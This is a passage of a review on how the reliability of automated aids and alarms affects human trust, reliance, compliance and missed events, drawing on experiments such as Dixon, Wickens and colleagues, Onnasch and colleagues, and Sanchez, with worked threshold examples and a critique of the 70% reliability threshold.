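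The researchers may have underestimated the effect by excluding four students who were right less than half the time when the 82% aid gave wrong suggestions about difficult shapes. They took these scores as a sign that the students were not engaging with the task. But a student who sensibly deferred to a good aid whenever a shape was hard to judge would also have scored this low, so the four may have been the clearest examples of the behaviour the experiment was meant to detect.

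Across all trials as they occurred, Zhang and colleagues found that students judged the difficult shapes about two percentage points more accurately with the 82% aid than with the 50% aid. With the 82% aid, they were only about one point more accurate than with no aid, a difference small enough to be chance. Students appear to have been more accurate with the 50% aid when right and wrong suggestions are analyzed separately, but that analysis gives both kinds equal weight, even though the 82% aid was wrong in fewer than one in five trials.

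In a second experiment, another 36 students did the same task, but the two aids and the unaided trials now appeared in random order. Wrong suggestions again lowered accuracy on difficult shapes, but the researchers reported no sign that those from the better aid lowered it more. Each aid had its own cartoon figure, but the students may not have had the time or attention to keep track of which figure belonged to the better aid. Participants in the 2019 experiment with several displays had the same difficulty. People can hardly trust the better aid more if they can't remember which one it is, so the effect of reliability on wrong advice probably depends on people having a clear impression of the aid.

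### Trust without reliance

A change in trust does not always change what people do. Chavaillaz, Wastell and Sauer (2016) assigned each of 39 people to an aid that was right 60%, 80% or 100% of the time. After three hours of training in which the aid never failed, they ran a simulated process control system for two and a half hours. They could switch at any time among five levels of automation, which ranged from very little help to a great deal.

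People trusted the less reliable aids less but did not reduce their reliance on them. They generally coped well when the aid failed, though people with less reliable aids were slower to diagnose faults. Training may partly explain this result, because all three groups had spent hours with a perfect aid before the test. The experiment also provides little evidence about wrong advice from very reliable aids, since the 100% group never received any.

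In a follow-up experiment that also varied the training, forty people trained with automation that was right 100% or 50% of the time, then worked with automation that was right 100% or 60% of the time. The training had little influence on their later performance, but the researchers observed complacency when the system was highly reliable. Most people chose a level of automation that did most of the work but left the decisions to them, and they rarely changed it.

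### Information or a recommendation

Several experiments suggest that people recover better from wrong information than from a wrong recommendation. For example, a navigation device can show traffic on a map or tell the driver to turn left. If the traffic data are wrong, a driver looking at the map still has to choose a route and may notice a problem, while a driver told to turn left has less reason to think about the route.

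In Crocoll and Coury's (1990) simulated air-defence task, an aid gave people information about an aircraft's status, a recommendation about what to do, or both. When the aid was wrong, performance fell most among people who had only the recommendation.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) found a similar pattern with 27 pilots who flew simulated approaches in icing conditions. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail require different responses, so a pilot who misdiagnoses the problem can make it worse. One display showed where the ice was, and another showed the recommended response. Both displays helped when they were right, but pilots did worse with a wrong display than with none, especially when it recommended actions.

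McGuirl and Sarter (2006) did not replicate the difference between the two displays in a later icing experiment with 30 instructor pilots. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated indication of the aid's confidence in its current assessment. Pilots with the updated indication had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. A confidence level for each case can help pilots work out which advice to reject, which an overall percentage can't do because it only makes them more or less ready to accept advice in general.

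In another simulated battlefield experiment, wrong recommendations did reduce accuracy more than wrong information did, whether the task lasted 10 or 30 minutes. In the 30-minute task, they also slowed people down more.

An often-cited 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments on this point ranked the automated systems in each experiment by how much of the work they took over, from gathering information to choosing and carrying out an action. It then tested whether people did better or worse as the degree of automation rose, and expressed the relationship as a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1.

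A higher degree of automation was correlated with better performance when the automation worked (.51), and with worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task themselves (−.34). Both correlations were stronger (.68 and −.90) in six experiments that compared automation for analysing information with automation for choosing an action. The researchers concluded that the risk is greatest when a system goes from helping people understand a situation to helping them choose what to do.

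The −.90 is less impressive than it looks. Only two of the six experiments appear to have measured how people coped after a breakdown, so the figure is an average of two results. It is also based on ranks instead of effect sizes, so a small but significant difference counted as much as a large one.

More importantly, a breakdown differs from wrong advice in how easy it is to notice. People whose aid has stopped working know that it has, and their main problem is picking up a task they have not been doing, whereas people who receive a wrong recommendation have to realise that something is wrong. The meta-analysis counted commission errors under a separate heading, together with omission errors and tests of how well people knew what was going on, as possible signs that people had lost track of the situation. The overall correlation for these combined measures was weaker (−.29).

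The experiments that directly compared wrong information with wrong recommendations are therefore better evidence on commission errors than the meta-analysis, even though each is small and one attempt at replication failed. Most of them varied the kind of help but not its reliability. Rovira and colleagues varied both, but their more reliable aid was still wrong 20% of the time, so we can't infer from their results how people would treat the occasional wrong recommendation from an aid that is right 99% of the time.

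## Does it matter whether the system misses events or raises false alarms?

Most real alarm systems both miss events and raise false alarms, unlike the alarms in many of the monitoring experiments. The mix of errors strongly affects how people respond. False alarms tend to make people slower to act on alarms, and sometimes lead them to ignore true ones. Missed events make people check more when there is no alarm. Researchers still disagree about how separate these effects are and which type of error does more harm.

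### How a threshold trades one error for the other

A smoke detector sounds when the smoke in the air exceeds a threshold. Burnt toast can produce more smoke than a smouldering sofa, so no threshold separates every fire from harmless smoke. If the manufacturer lowers the threshold, the detector will miss fewer fires but raise more false alarms. A higher threshold has the opposite effect, while a better sensor could reduce both errors.

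Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), deliberately traded misses for false alarms. They gave student pilots a traffic display with an alert that missed 10 of 46 conflicts with other aircraft and raised 10 false alarms. In a second experiment, they lowered the alert's threshold, and it missed 4 conflicts and raised 16 false alarms. The alert was right in 60 of 80 cases (75%) in both experiments, even though the mix of errors changed.

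Designers usually set alarm thresholds low because they expect a missed event to be worse than a false alarm. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach and says it causes the large number of false alarms in almost all safety-related workplaces. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, describe the same policy in software that detects underwater mines in sonar images.

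Low thresholds cause the most trouble when events are rare. Suppose 1% of cases are critical events, and an alarm system flags 95% of them but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the other cases. In 10,000 cases, the system flags 95 of the 100 events and raises 495 false alarms in the other 9,900 cases. It is right 95% of the time, but only 95 of its 590 alarms (16%) are true.

If an alarm system detects 95% of events and gives false alarms in 5% of non-events, an engineer could raise its threshold until false alarms occur in only 1% of non-events, but it would then miss more events. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical model of such systems, can be used to estimate how many. In its simplest version, the readings for events and for non-events form two bell curves of equal width. The original hit and false-alarm rates put the centres of these curves 3.29 standard deviations apart.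 A false-alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the centre for non-events, which is 0.96 below the centre for events. About 83% of events exceed this threshold, so the system would miss about 17% of events instead of 5%.

| In 10,000 cases | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Events flagged | 95 | 83 |
| Events missed | 5 | 17 |
| False alarms | 495 | 99 |
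| Share of alarms that are true | 16% | 46% |
| Reliability | 95% | 98.8% |

Reliability rises to almost 99%, even though the system now misses more than three times as many events. An alarm that never sounded would be right 99% of the time. When events are rare, overall reliability is therefore almost useless for predicting what users will have to deal with.

Wickens and Colcombe note that well over half of the alarms may be false in some systems that warn air traffic controllers of conflicts between aircraft.

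### Compliance and reliance

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer separated compliance with alarms from reliance on silence because the two should depend on different facts. People should decide whether to comply based on the share of alarms that are true, and whether to rely on silence based on the share of silences that are correct.

With the lower threshold in the table, 16% of alarms are true and 99.95% of silences are correct, so the user has almost no reason to check during silence but good reason to doubt an alarm. How much doubt is sensible also depends on the consequences of each error. There are about five false alarms for every true one, so acting on all of them without checking is worthwhile only if failing to respond to an event is more than about five times as bad as responding needlessly. This is easily true of a fire alarm in a hotel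 but may not be true of a car alarm in the street.

According to this analysis, more false alarms should reduce compliance without affecting reliance. More missed events should reduce reliance without affecting compliance, because a system that misses many events can still be right whenever it sounds an alarm. People who rely on the system less check more for themselves, which should help them catch the events it misses but takes time away from their other tasks.

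### Delayed and ignored alarms

Evidence that false alarms reduce compliance goes back to the 1980s, when Breznitz published a book on the "cry-wolf" effect. According to Onnasch and colleagues, his work covers the extreme case, in which people have had so many false alarms that they refuse to respond. They cite a 1995 laboratory study by Getty and colleagues for the milder and more common effect, in which people respond late because they know from experience that many alarms are false. Bliss and colleagues found in the same year that most people answered roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, rather than all or none of them.

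A late response often means that the person is checking the alarm. Checking can be worth the delay, especially if the evidence improves with time. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that pilots who responded later to a traffic alert judged conflicts better partly because the aircraft had moved closer and their paths had become clearer. The same delay would do more harm than good if someone had only a few seconds to avoid a collision.

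Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, measured both delays and ignored alarms, and counted ignored alarms separately from failures that the aid had missed. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while they watched a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to work out the gauge's value and press a key when it left a safe range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. The value left the safe range in half of the 80 trials.

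One group had no aid, and another had a spoken alert that was always right. The other two groups had alerts that were right in 60% of trials. One of these alerts raised 32 false alarms and missed no failures, while the other missed 32 of the 40 failures and raised no false alarms. The researchers told participants in advance which kind of error to expect.

| | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
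|---|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged, out of 40 | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| True alarms answered | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Average response time after a true alarm | 0.41 seconds | 1.69 seconds | 0.37 seconds |
| False alarms acted on | None occurred | 35% | None occurred |
| Operator miss rate | No misses occurred | No misses occurred | 5% |

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took about four times as long to answer a true alarm as students with the perfect aid. They still answered most true alarms and rejected about two-thirds of the false ones, so they evidently read the gauge before deciding. Misses by the aid had no detectable effect on how quickly students answered alarms, as Meyer's analysis predicts.

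These percentages imply that users of the false-alarm-prone aid left about 2.8 of the 40 failures unanswered, even though the aid flagged all of them. Users of the miss-prone aid, which flagged only eight, left about 1.6 unanswered. The difference is only about one failure per person, and a few of the unanswered failures may have been premature key presses, since participants could respond only once per trial. Even so, people whose aid flagged every failure left no fewer unanswered than people whose aid missed 80% of them.

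The 5% operator miss rate is also far below the rates in many of the complacency experiments. These students had good reason to watch the gauge, because they knew that the aid missed failures, and a failure occurred in two out of five trials. They also had at least 18 seconds to notice each one. The result shows how well people can compensate for an alarm they know is bad, but it is little evidence of how they would do with an alarm that misses one event in a hundred.

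### Are the two tendencies independent?

Meyer's predictions treat compliance and reliance as separate responses. Dixon and Wickens, in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (2006), tested this with pilots who flew a simulated drone along a route, searched for targets on the ground and monitored four gauges with the help of an auditory alert. The pilots did worse on the gauges when the alert gave false alarms, and worse on the other tasks when it missed events. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance were relatively independent.

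The same data contained a sign that false alarms also affected reliance, but the measures were too weak to be conclusive. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues found further evidence through eye-tracking in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005), which compared a perfect alert with alerts that were 60% reliable. People with many false alarms looked more at the gauges and less at their other tasks. Meyer's analysis predicts this shift only for people whose alert misses events. People with a miss-prone alert looked at the gauges even more than people with no alert, yet did worse at monitoring them.

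Dixon and colleagues designed the experiment with the difficult gauge to give a clearer answer. They scored steering only in the seconds before a failure or an alarm, when people whose aid never missed a failure could safely ignore the gauge. The group whose aid gave false alarms still had an average steering error of 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for people with a perfect aid or none. The group whose aid missed failures averaged 182, which was not significantly different from the false-alarm group. False alarms apparently reduced reliance at least as much as misses did.

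This inference has a weakness, because users of the false-alarm-prone aid may have looked at the gauge early to save time, which would worsen their steering even if they fully trusted the silence. The aid sounded in 72 of 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, so users knew that they would almost certainly have to check the gauge within seconds. The researchers doubted this explanation because a head start should have made responses to alarms faster, but responses were slower. They also suggested that frequent alarms may disrupt other work, or that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to distrust the whole system.

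Another experiment avoided several of these problems. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, after seeing a red or green rectangle that signaled whether to expect one. For some students, the researchers varied the accuracy of the red signals (75% or 95%) and kept the green ones 90% accurate. For the others, they did the reverse. When red signals were only 75% accurate, students showed no measurable reliance on the green ones, although these were still 90% accurate. The accuracy of green signals did not detectably affect how students used the red ones, but with only 15 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

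Both signals were equally visible in this experiment, and students learned after each trial whether they had been right. False alarms were therefore no more noticeable than misses, but they still reduced reliance. People may worry more about missing something than about responding needlessly, and so go back to checking whenever they have any reason to doubt the system. In a separate experiment, compliance fell by about a quarter when the share of true alarms fell from 90% to 70%, while reliance fell by about a quarter when the share of correct silences fell only from 98% to 93%.

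In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) also made misses and false alarms equally noticeable. Sixty-eight people monitored drones with a collision-avoidance aid that was prone to one or the other. People complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the false-alarm-prone one, as Meyer's analysis predicts. Both kinds of error lowered trust by similar amounts.

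Because the loss of trust is similar, a trust questionnaire can hide opposite changes in behaviour. But a comparison between two imperfect aids can't show whether the two tendencies are fully independent. People would rely more on the false-alarm-prone aid even if false alarms reduced reliance somewhat, as long as misses reduced it more.

In another experiment, people searched aerial photographs for weapons with an aid that either missed weapons or raised false alarms. As Meyer's analysis predicts, false alarms mainly affected compliance and misses mainly affected reliance, though each also had a smaller effect on the other tendency. Together, the experiments support the view that compliance and reliance are partly separate. False alarms have affected reliance in several different tasks, but there is less evidence that misses affect compliance.

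### Which error does more harm?

Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms were worse than misses. People with an aid prone to false alarms were slower and less accurate on the gauge than people with one prone to misses, and did worse than people with no aid.

Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found weak evidence for the opposite view, that misses are worse than false alarms. They studied controllers who looked for conflicts between aircraft, some of which were manoeuvring without the controllers' direction. Controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with reliable automation than without it, but their performance fell significantly when the automation was imperfect. They tended to do worse when the automation was prone to misses than when it was prone to false alarms, though the researchers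 call this trend marginal.

The student pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments distinguished conflicts from non-conflicts much more accurately with the lower threshold, and they also steered better. Their response times did not differ significantly overall, though they took about a second longer with the lower threshold when the steering was easy. The researchers could not fully explain the large gain in accuracy. They tested the two thresholds in separate experiments with 12 pilots each, so some of the gain may reflect differences between the groups.

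In *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, Sanchez (2006) tested a much more reliable aid. Sixty younger and 60 older adults drove a simulated farm vehicle for an hour and had to avoid deer. An alarm flagged most of the deer, but drivers could check for deer themselves only by holding down a key, and they could not steer while holding it. The aid was right in 95.4% of 240 fifteen-second periods. It made either ten false alarms or ten misses, followed by one error of the other kind. The penalty was the same for failing to avoid a deer as for swerving at a false alarm.

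People whose system gave false alarms looked outside more often during alarms, and people whose system missed events looked outside more often when it was silent. The system was silent for about three-quarters of the hour, so people whose system missed events had far more to check. They looked outside more overall and were worse at both steering and avoiding deer.

Some of the disagreement may come from how often the alarms were true. By each experiment's counts, 56% of the alarms were true in the study by Dixon and colleagues, compared with about 72% at Wickens and Colcombe's lower threshold and 83% for Sanchez's false-alarm-prone aid. A few false alarms may be worth accepting in exchange for fewer misses, but an alarm that is true only slightly more than half the time slows people down every time it sounds. This explanation is tentative because the tasks differed in many other ways. Wickens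 and Colcombe warn against extending their result to very low thresholds, where most alarms would be false.

### The timing of errors

Sanchez also varied when the aid's errors occurred. A third of the participants encountered them throughout the hour, a third only in the first half and a third only in the second half. Those who encountered them only in the second half trusted the aid less at the end, although it had made the same number of errors for everyone. Older adults in this group also gave lower estimates of its reliability. The other participants had either just spent half an hour with an aid that made no errors or encountered errors at a slower rate, so recent experience seems to have counted for more than the aid's full record.

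Participants took time to adapt to the type of error their system made. Among younger adults who encountered errors throughout the hour, those whose system raised false alarms learned within the first half-hour that they could stop checking when it was silent. Those whose system missed events took about half an hour to start trusting its alarms, even though every alarm up to then had been true. A short experiment could therefore find that both groups check alarms equally often and wrongly suggest that the type of error makes no difference.

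Older adults whose aid missed events throughout the hour never made this adjustment and kept checking nearly every alarm. Most of the 20 young people with farming experience whom Sanchez tested separately did the same. He suggests that people used to robust farm machinery may have taken any error as a sign that the aid was broken. Older adults who first spent half an hour with a perfect aid did learn to trust the alarms, and continued to trust them after the misses began. Early misses may therefore reduce compliance as well as reliance in some people, though all the participants had also experienced a false alarm in training, which gave them a reason to check.

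### Why no single curve links reliability to missed events

How lower reliability affects the number of unanswered events depends on which kind of system error increases. If the system misses more events, users will probably check more and catch a larger share of the events it misses. If it raises more false alarms, users have no additional missed events to catch, but they may ignore more true alarms. Lowering the alarm threshold makes the system miss fewer events but raise more false alarms.

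The next table applies this to the two thresholds in the earlier example. The system's errors are the same as before. The figures for the person are invented, based on the assumption that the person answers fewer alarms when most are false, and checks for events when there is no alarm only if the system misses enough of them to make checking worthwhile.

| Out of 100 events | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
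|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 95% | 98.8% |
| Events flagged | 95 | 83 |
| True alarms the person ignores | 19 | 4 |
| Events the system misses | 5 | 17 |
| Omission errors | 5 | 12 |
| Total unanswered events | 24 | 16 |

The less reliable system, which has the lower threshold, produces fewer than half as many omission errors but leaves 50% more events unanswered. An experimenter would therefore recommend the lower threshold if they counted only omission errors, but the higher one if they counted all unanswered events.

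The result would reverse if the person answered more than about 88% of the true alarms at the lower threshold, because fewer than 16 events would then go unanswered. The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment answered 93% of true alarms even when almost half of all alarms were false. But they got an alarm nearly every 30 seconds, earned bonuses for good performance and could check each alarm on a gauge in front of them. A night-shift worker who has a long walk to the machine, and whose alarm is false five times out of six, might well ignore more of the true alarms.

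## Does a more reliable system still leave fewer errors overall?

Even if people miss a larger share of a more reliable system's failures, it usually fails so much less often that the total number of errors still falls. There are exceptions, and some systems are so unreliable that people do better without them. People can also make up for a poor alarm by neglecting their other work, which a count of missed events doesn't include.

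### When a better alarm backfires

Suppose an alarm only misses events and the person answers every alarm. The share of events that nobody catches is then:

uncaught errors = (1 − reliability) × operator miss rate

If the alarm flags 90% of events and the person misses half of the rest, the two together miss 5% of all events.

When reliability rises from r₁ to r₂, the operator miss rate may rise too, from m₁ to m₂. More events go uncaught only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the failures shrink:

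m₂ / m₁ > (1 − r₁) / (1 − r₂)

After a large improvement in reliability, the total number of missed failures can rise only if users miss a much larger share of them. Between 87% and 99.7% reliability, the lowest and highest levels in Bailey and Scerbo's experiments, failures fall from 13% of events to 0.3%, or about 43-fold. A miss rate can't exceed 100%, so it can grow 43-fold only if it starts below 2.3%. The total could therefore rise only if people caught nearly 98% of failures at the lower level. Otherwise, the more reliable system would leave fewer missed failures even if its users missed every one.

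Smaller improvements are easier to cancel out:

| Rise in reliability | Failures shrink by a factor of | The total can rise only if people first caught more than |
|---|---|---|
| 56.25% to 87.5% | 3.5 | 71% of failures |
| 87% to 98% | 6.5 | 85% of failures |
| 98% to 99.7% | 6.7 | 85% of failures |
| 87% to 99.7% | 43 | 98% of failures |

In the 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, a more reliable system probably left more failures uncaught. People missed about 13 of the 20 failures when reliability was constant and high, but only about eight of the 45 when it alternated between high and low. The alternating system failed 2.25 times as often, but people using the constant system were 3.7 times as likely to miss a failure.

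The figure of 13 is approximate because it is based on the average detection rate for both constant groups. The automation's constancy, rather than its level of reliability, probably caused the result. But an engineer who replaces an erratic system with a steady and somewhat more reliable one changes both at once, and could get the same disappointing result.

### Four alarms compared with none

Onnasch and colleagues measured joint performance directly at four levels of reliability. They randomly assigned 65 students to five groups of 13. The students steered, managed fuel and monitored four engine gauges in the MATB for three ten-minute blocks. One group had no alarm. The other four had a red warning light that came on for 68.75%, 75%, 87.5% or 93.75% of the 16 malfunctions in each block and never gave a false alarm.

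Unlike the automation in the earlier MATB experiments, the light did not correct the fault, so the student still had to find the faulty gauge and press its key within ten seconds. The researchers told students that the alarm was imperfect but not how often it failed, and asked them to give all three tasks equal priority.

The table gives the results for all 48 malfunctions. The paper does not report how many unflagged events students caught, so the last column is calculated from its averages, assuming that students answered every alarm. For the groups with an alarm, the formula is (joint performance − reliability) / (1 − reliability).

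| Alarm's reliability | Events flagged | Joint performance | Uncaught events per person | Implied share of unflagged events caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0 | 73.2% | 12.8 | 73% |
| 68.75% | 33 | 90.7% | 4.5 | 70% |
| 75% | 36 | 92.5% | 3.6 | 70% |
| 87.5% | 42 | 93.3% | 3.2 | 46% |
| 93.75% | 45 | 95.8% | 2.0 | 33% |

All four groups with an alarm did significantly better than the group without one. For three of them this was almost inevitable, because students without an alarm missed 27% of events and even the 75% alarm missed only 25%. Students in those three groups could have beaten the unaided average by answering every alarm and otherwise ignoring the gauges. Only the group with the least reliable alarm had to catch some events the alarm missed to do better than the unaided group.

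The best alarm failed one-fifth as often as the worst, while the implied miss rate slightly more than doubled, from 30% to 67%. The number of uncaught events therefore fell by more than half, but the differences among the four alarm groups were not statistically significant. Onnasch and colleagues conclude that students compensated very effectively for the worse alarms. It is also possible that the better alarms produced a real improvement that groups of 13 were too small to establish.

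The implied decline in detection from 70% to 33% is even less certain. The best alarm failed to flag only three events per person, and students left an average of two events uncaught. If both were unflagged, students caught one of the three unflagged events, but if one was an alarm they answered too late, they caught two. The percentages in the last column assume that every uncaught event was unflagged, so they are lower bounds. If every group had failed to answer 3% of its alarms, the four figures would be 77%, 79%, 67% and 78%, with no clear decline. That rate is plausible, since students with a perfect aid in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues left 4% of true alarms unanswered.

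The experiment is therefore good evidence that an alarm can help even if it misses many events, but weak evidence that better alarms made these students watch the gauges less carefully.

### The 70% threshold

Researchers often cite 70% as the reliability below which having an aid is worse than having none. The figure comes from a 2007 synthesis by Wickens and Dixon, *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, which compared people who had an imperfect aid with people who had none.

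According to Rein and colleagues, Wickens and Dixon derived the 70% threshold from 35 comparisons. They scored each comparison 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons from experiments with several reliability levels scored 2 or −2. They then fitted a straight line to the scores. More reliable aids had better scores, and the line crossed zero at 70% reliability. Wickens and Dixon also found, according to Onnasch and colleagues, that people and highly reliable systems together caught more events, even though the people may have missed more of the systems' failures.

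Reviews disagree about how precise the threshold is. Rein and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%, while Onnasch and colleagues give 65% to 75%. The wider interval is probably correct, because Rein and colleagues describe the calculation in detail. Its width is 14 points, which may explain why some reviews report a standard error of 14 points. A standard error that large would imply an interval of about 43% to 97%, making the threshold almost meaningless.

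Even the correct interval may overstate how precisely the threshold is known, because the scores depend partly on sample size. An experiment can score 0 despite a large benefit if it is small, or 1 for a trivial benefit if it is huge. Rein and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with effect sizes, which measure how far apart two groups are relative to the spread of individual results. They dropped several studies that lacked a suitable comparison without automation, including the 1993 complacency study, and added three others. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, they estimated the threshold at 65%, with an interval of 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in how much an aid helped.

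The interval also does not account for differences between the studies in their data. All eight comparisons below 67% reliability come from two papers by Dixon, Wickens and their colleagues, and so do all nine in which the aid made performance worse. People in those two papers' experiments had to steer or fly while monitoring gauges. Most other studies gave people a single task, such as searching an image for a target, and two comparisons at 67% reliability showed very large benefits. The threshold may therefore reflect the difficulty of the tasks in those two papers as much as the unreliability of the aids.

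The 68.75% group in the experiment by Onnasch and colleagues can't refute the 70% threshold, although it seems to contradict it because the alarm raised detection from 73% to 91%. It is only one group, it is very close to the threshold, and the threshold is an uncertain estimate. Onnasch and colleagues also measured reliability as the share of malfunctions that the alarm flagged, whereas the synthesis used the share of all cases, including non-events, that the aid got right. These measures can differ widely. One aid in the data of Rein and colleagues was right in 95% of cases but flagged only 40% of the events. Rein and colleagues found no reliable relationship between the share of events an aid flagged and how much it helped, so the 70% threshold should not be applied to alarms whose reliability is measured only by the share of events they flag.

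A more basic reason to doubt that any single threshold exists is that the break-even reliability depends on how many events people miss without the alarm. An alarm that only misses events is worse than no alarm if (1 − reliability) × the share of unflagged events that people miss is greater than the share of all events they miss when they work alone. Suppose people miss 30% of the events the alarm fails to flag. The alarm then has to flag only 10% of events to break even if people would miss 27% without it, as in the experiment by Onnasch and colleagues, but 83% if they would miss just 5%.

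An alarm may offer little to people who already do well without one. In the drone experiment by Wickens and colleagues, pilots without an alarm detected 92% of system failures while they were busy inspecting a target. Equally busy pilots with a 60% reliable alarm detected 58% if the alarm was prone to misses and 42% if it was prone to false alarms. All the groups detected every failure when they were less busy.

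Later papers nonetheless cite the threshold as a general rule, and some raise it. Wickens and Colcombe put it at about 75%, and Zhang and colleagues at 70% to 75%. A designer would learn more by measuring how well people do the specific task without help.

### Costs to other tasks

Compensating for a poor alarm takes time away from other tasks. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, the students who caught nearly all of their aid's misses steered worse than students with a perfect aid.

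In the drone experiment by Wickens and colleagues, pilots also had to look for camouflaged targets on the ground. The table covers periods when their workload was low.

| Alarm | Time spent looking at gauges | Ground targets detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 89% |
| Perfect | 5.7% | 82% |
| 60% reliable, prone to false alarms | 11.3% | 75% |
| 60% reliable, prone to misses | 18.6% | 61% |

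Pilots with the miss-prone alarm found far fewer targets than pilots with no alarm. The differences in detection among the groups were only marginally significant (p = .10), so chance may account for some of them. Pilots with a perfect alarm also found fewer targets than pilots with none, although they spent less than half as much time looking at the gauges and more time looking at the ground.

Onnasch and colleagues also tracked where students looked. Students with the two best alarms spent little time on the gauges from the start. Those with the 68.75% alarm looked at the gauges more over time, until they watched them as much as students with no alarm did. This increase occurred only while the alarm was silent, as Meyer's analysis predicts. The worst alarm therefore improved detection without reducing the attention its users had to give the gauges.

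The effect on steering is harder to interpret. The 68.75% group began with the smallest steering error of all five groups (118) and got worse over the three blocks, ending at 127, while every other group improved. Onnasch and colleagues attribute this to the group watching the gauges more. But all five groups finished between 125 and 130, so this group, which had the least reliable alarm, ended no worse than the others. It may have had an unusually good first block.

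The better alarms also did not improve steering, even though they left students more time for it. The researchers suggest that the three tasks were so demanding that students were already steering as well as they could. They also warn that half an hour may be too short to show how much a poor alarm harms performance, because people may not be able to keep up such intensive checking for a whole shift.

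### Advice that people can reject

The formula needs a second term for an aid that makes recommendations, because people can go wrong by rejecting good advice as well as by accepting bad advice:

errors = (1 − reliability) × share of wrong advice accepted + reliability × share of right advice rejected

If an aid is right 95% of the time, someone who always accepts its advice makes five errors in 100 decisions. Someone who catches all the wrong advice but also rejects one in ten right recommendations makes an average of 9.5, assuming that rejecting right advice always leads to a worse choice. The more reliable the aid, the more errors people make by rejecting the same share of its right recommendations.

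People seem to lose some of the benefit of good aids this way. Wickens and Colcombe write that when an aid is more reliable than its user, the user does better with it than alone, but not as well as if they depended on it completely. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Rieger and Manzey in which people with an aid performed worse than the aid would have on its own.

As an aid becomes more reliable, people usually accept fewer wrong recommendations in total, even if they accept a larger share of the wrong ones. With the more transparent display that Gegoff and colleagues tested, people accepted 35% of the wrong recommendations from the 90% reliable aid and 24% of those from the 65% reliable one. Per 100 recommendations, that is at most three or four wrong ones accepted from the more reliable aid and about eight from the less reliable one.

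Two recent studies of AI advice compared the benefits of correct advice with the harm from wrong advice. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people who review court rulings against parties that did not respond to a claim. Reviewers followed some of the assistant's mistakes but caught most of them, and its correct advice helped more than its mistakes hurt. Reviewers with the assistant generally did better than either the assistant alone or unaided reviewers.

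In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an AI assistant helped people check facts in cases where the AI had little confidence in its judgement. The kinds of help that improved accuracy most when the AI was right also reduced it most when the AI was wrong, so they brought no overall gain. People did better when they saw only the evidence the AI had found, alongside search results. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and did not change significantly when it was wrong. The balance between gains and losses therefore depends on what an aid shows people as well as how often it is right.

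### Severity and skill

The formula counts every uncaught event equally, but the few failures that remain in a very reliable system may be the most serious ones. Engineers can most easily remove failures that are common and well understood, which leaves rare combinations of faults that nobody anticipated. If the average harm per uncaught event rises, total harm can increase even as the number of events falls. Raising reliability from 87% to 99.7% cuts failures 43-fold, which is hard for a rising miss rate to cancel out because the miss rate cannot exceed 100%. The harm from a single event has no such limit, and one plane crash can easily do more harm than 43 minor engine faults.

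The remaining failures may also be harder to see. In the MATB, a malfunction looks the same on the gauge whether or not the alarm detects it. Real alarms are more likely to miss faint or unusual signals, and so are people. The operator miss rate could therefore rise with reliability even if people checked as carefully as before. Researchers who estimate that rate from identical faults would then overestimate how often people catch the failures an alarm misses.

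Loss of skill develops more slowly. *What to Automate* (2013) lists it among the common problems of automation that always does the same share of the work. After years of working with a very good system, a person may have forgotten how to recognise a failure or what to do about it, and a half-hour laboratory session is too short to show this. One proposed remedy is adaptive automation, which leaves more of the work to the person in quiet periods and takes over more when demands increase.

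Finally, the formula gives uncaught errors as a share of events, but the number of events may also change. If an employer responds to a better alarm by asking each operator to supervise ten machines instead of two, each operator faces five times as many events. Even if the better alarm halved the share of events that go uncaught, there would be two and a half times as many uncaught events per operator.

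## Why does reliability change how people check a system?

Operators may check a reliable machine less for three reasons. They may have too many machines to supervise and more pressing work elsewhere, they may have come to trust the machine, or they may have decided that it fails too rarely to be worth much checking. The evidence supports parts of all three explanations, but none of them easily explains why some people looked at everything that contradicted a system's advice and followed the advice anyway.

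### Three explanations and their predictions

According to the attention explanation, people can't watch everything, so when a system handles one task well, they turn to the tasks it doesn't handle. If so, they should miss more failures when they have more to do, and few when monitoring is their only job.

The trust explanation adds learning, which Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review describes as two feedback loops. In the first, each time the system is right, the person trusts it a little more and checks it a little less. Because the system is usually right, skipping a check usually does no harm, which encourages the person to skip more. Psychologists call this "learned carelessness". In the second loop, a failure reduces trust and the person checks more. A very reliable system rarely fails, so its users will probably check it less and less.

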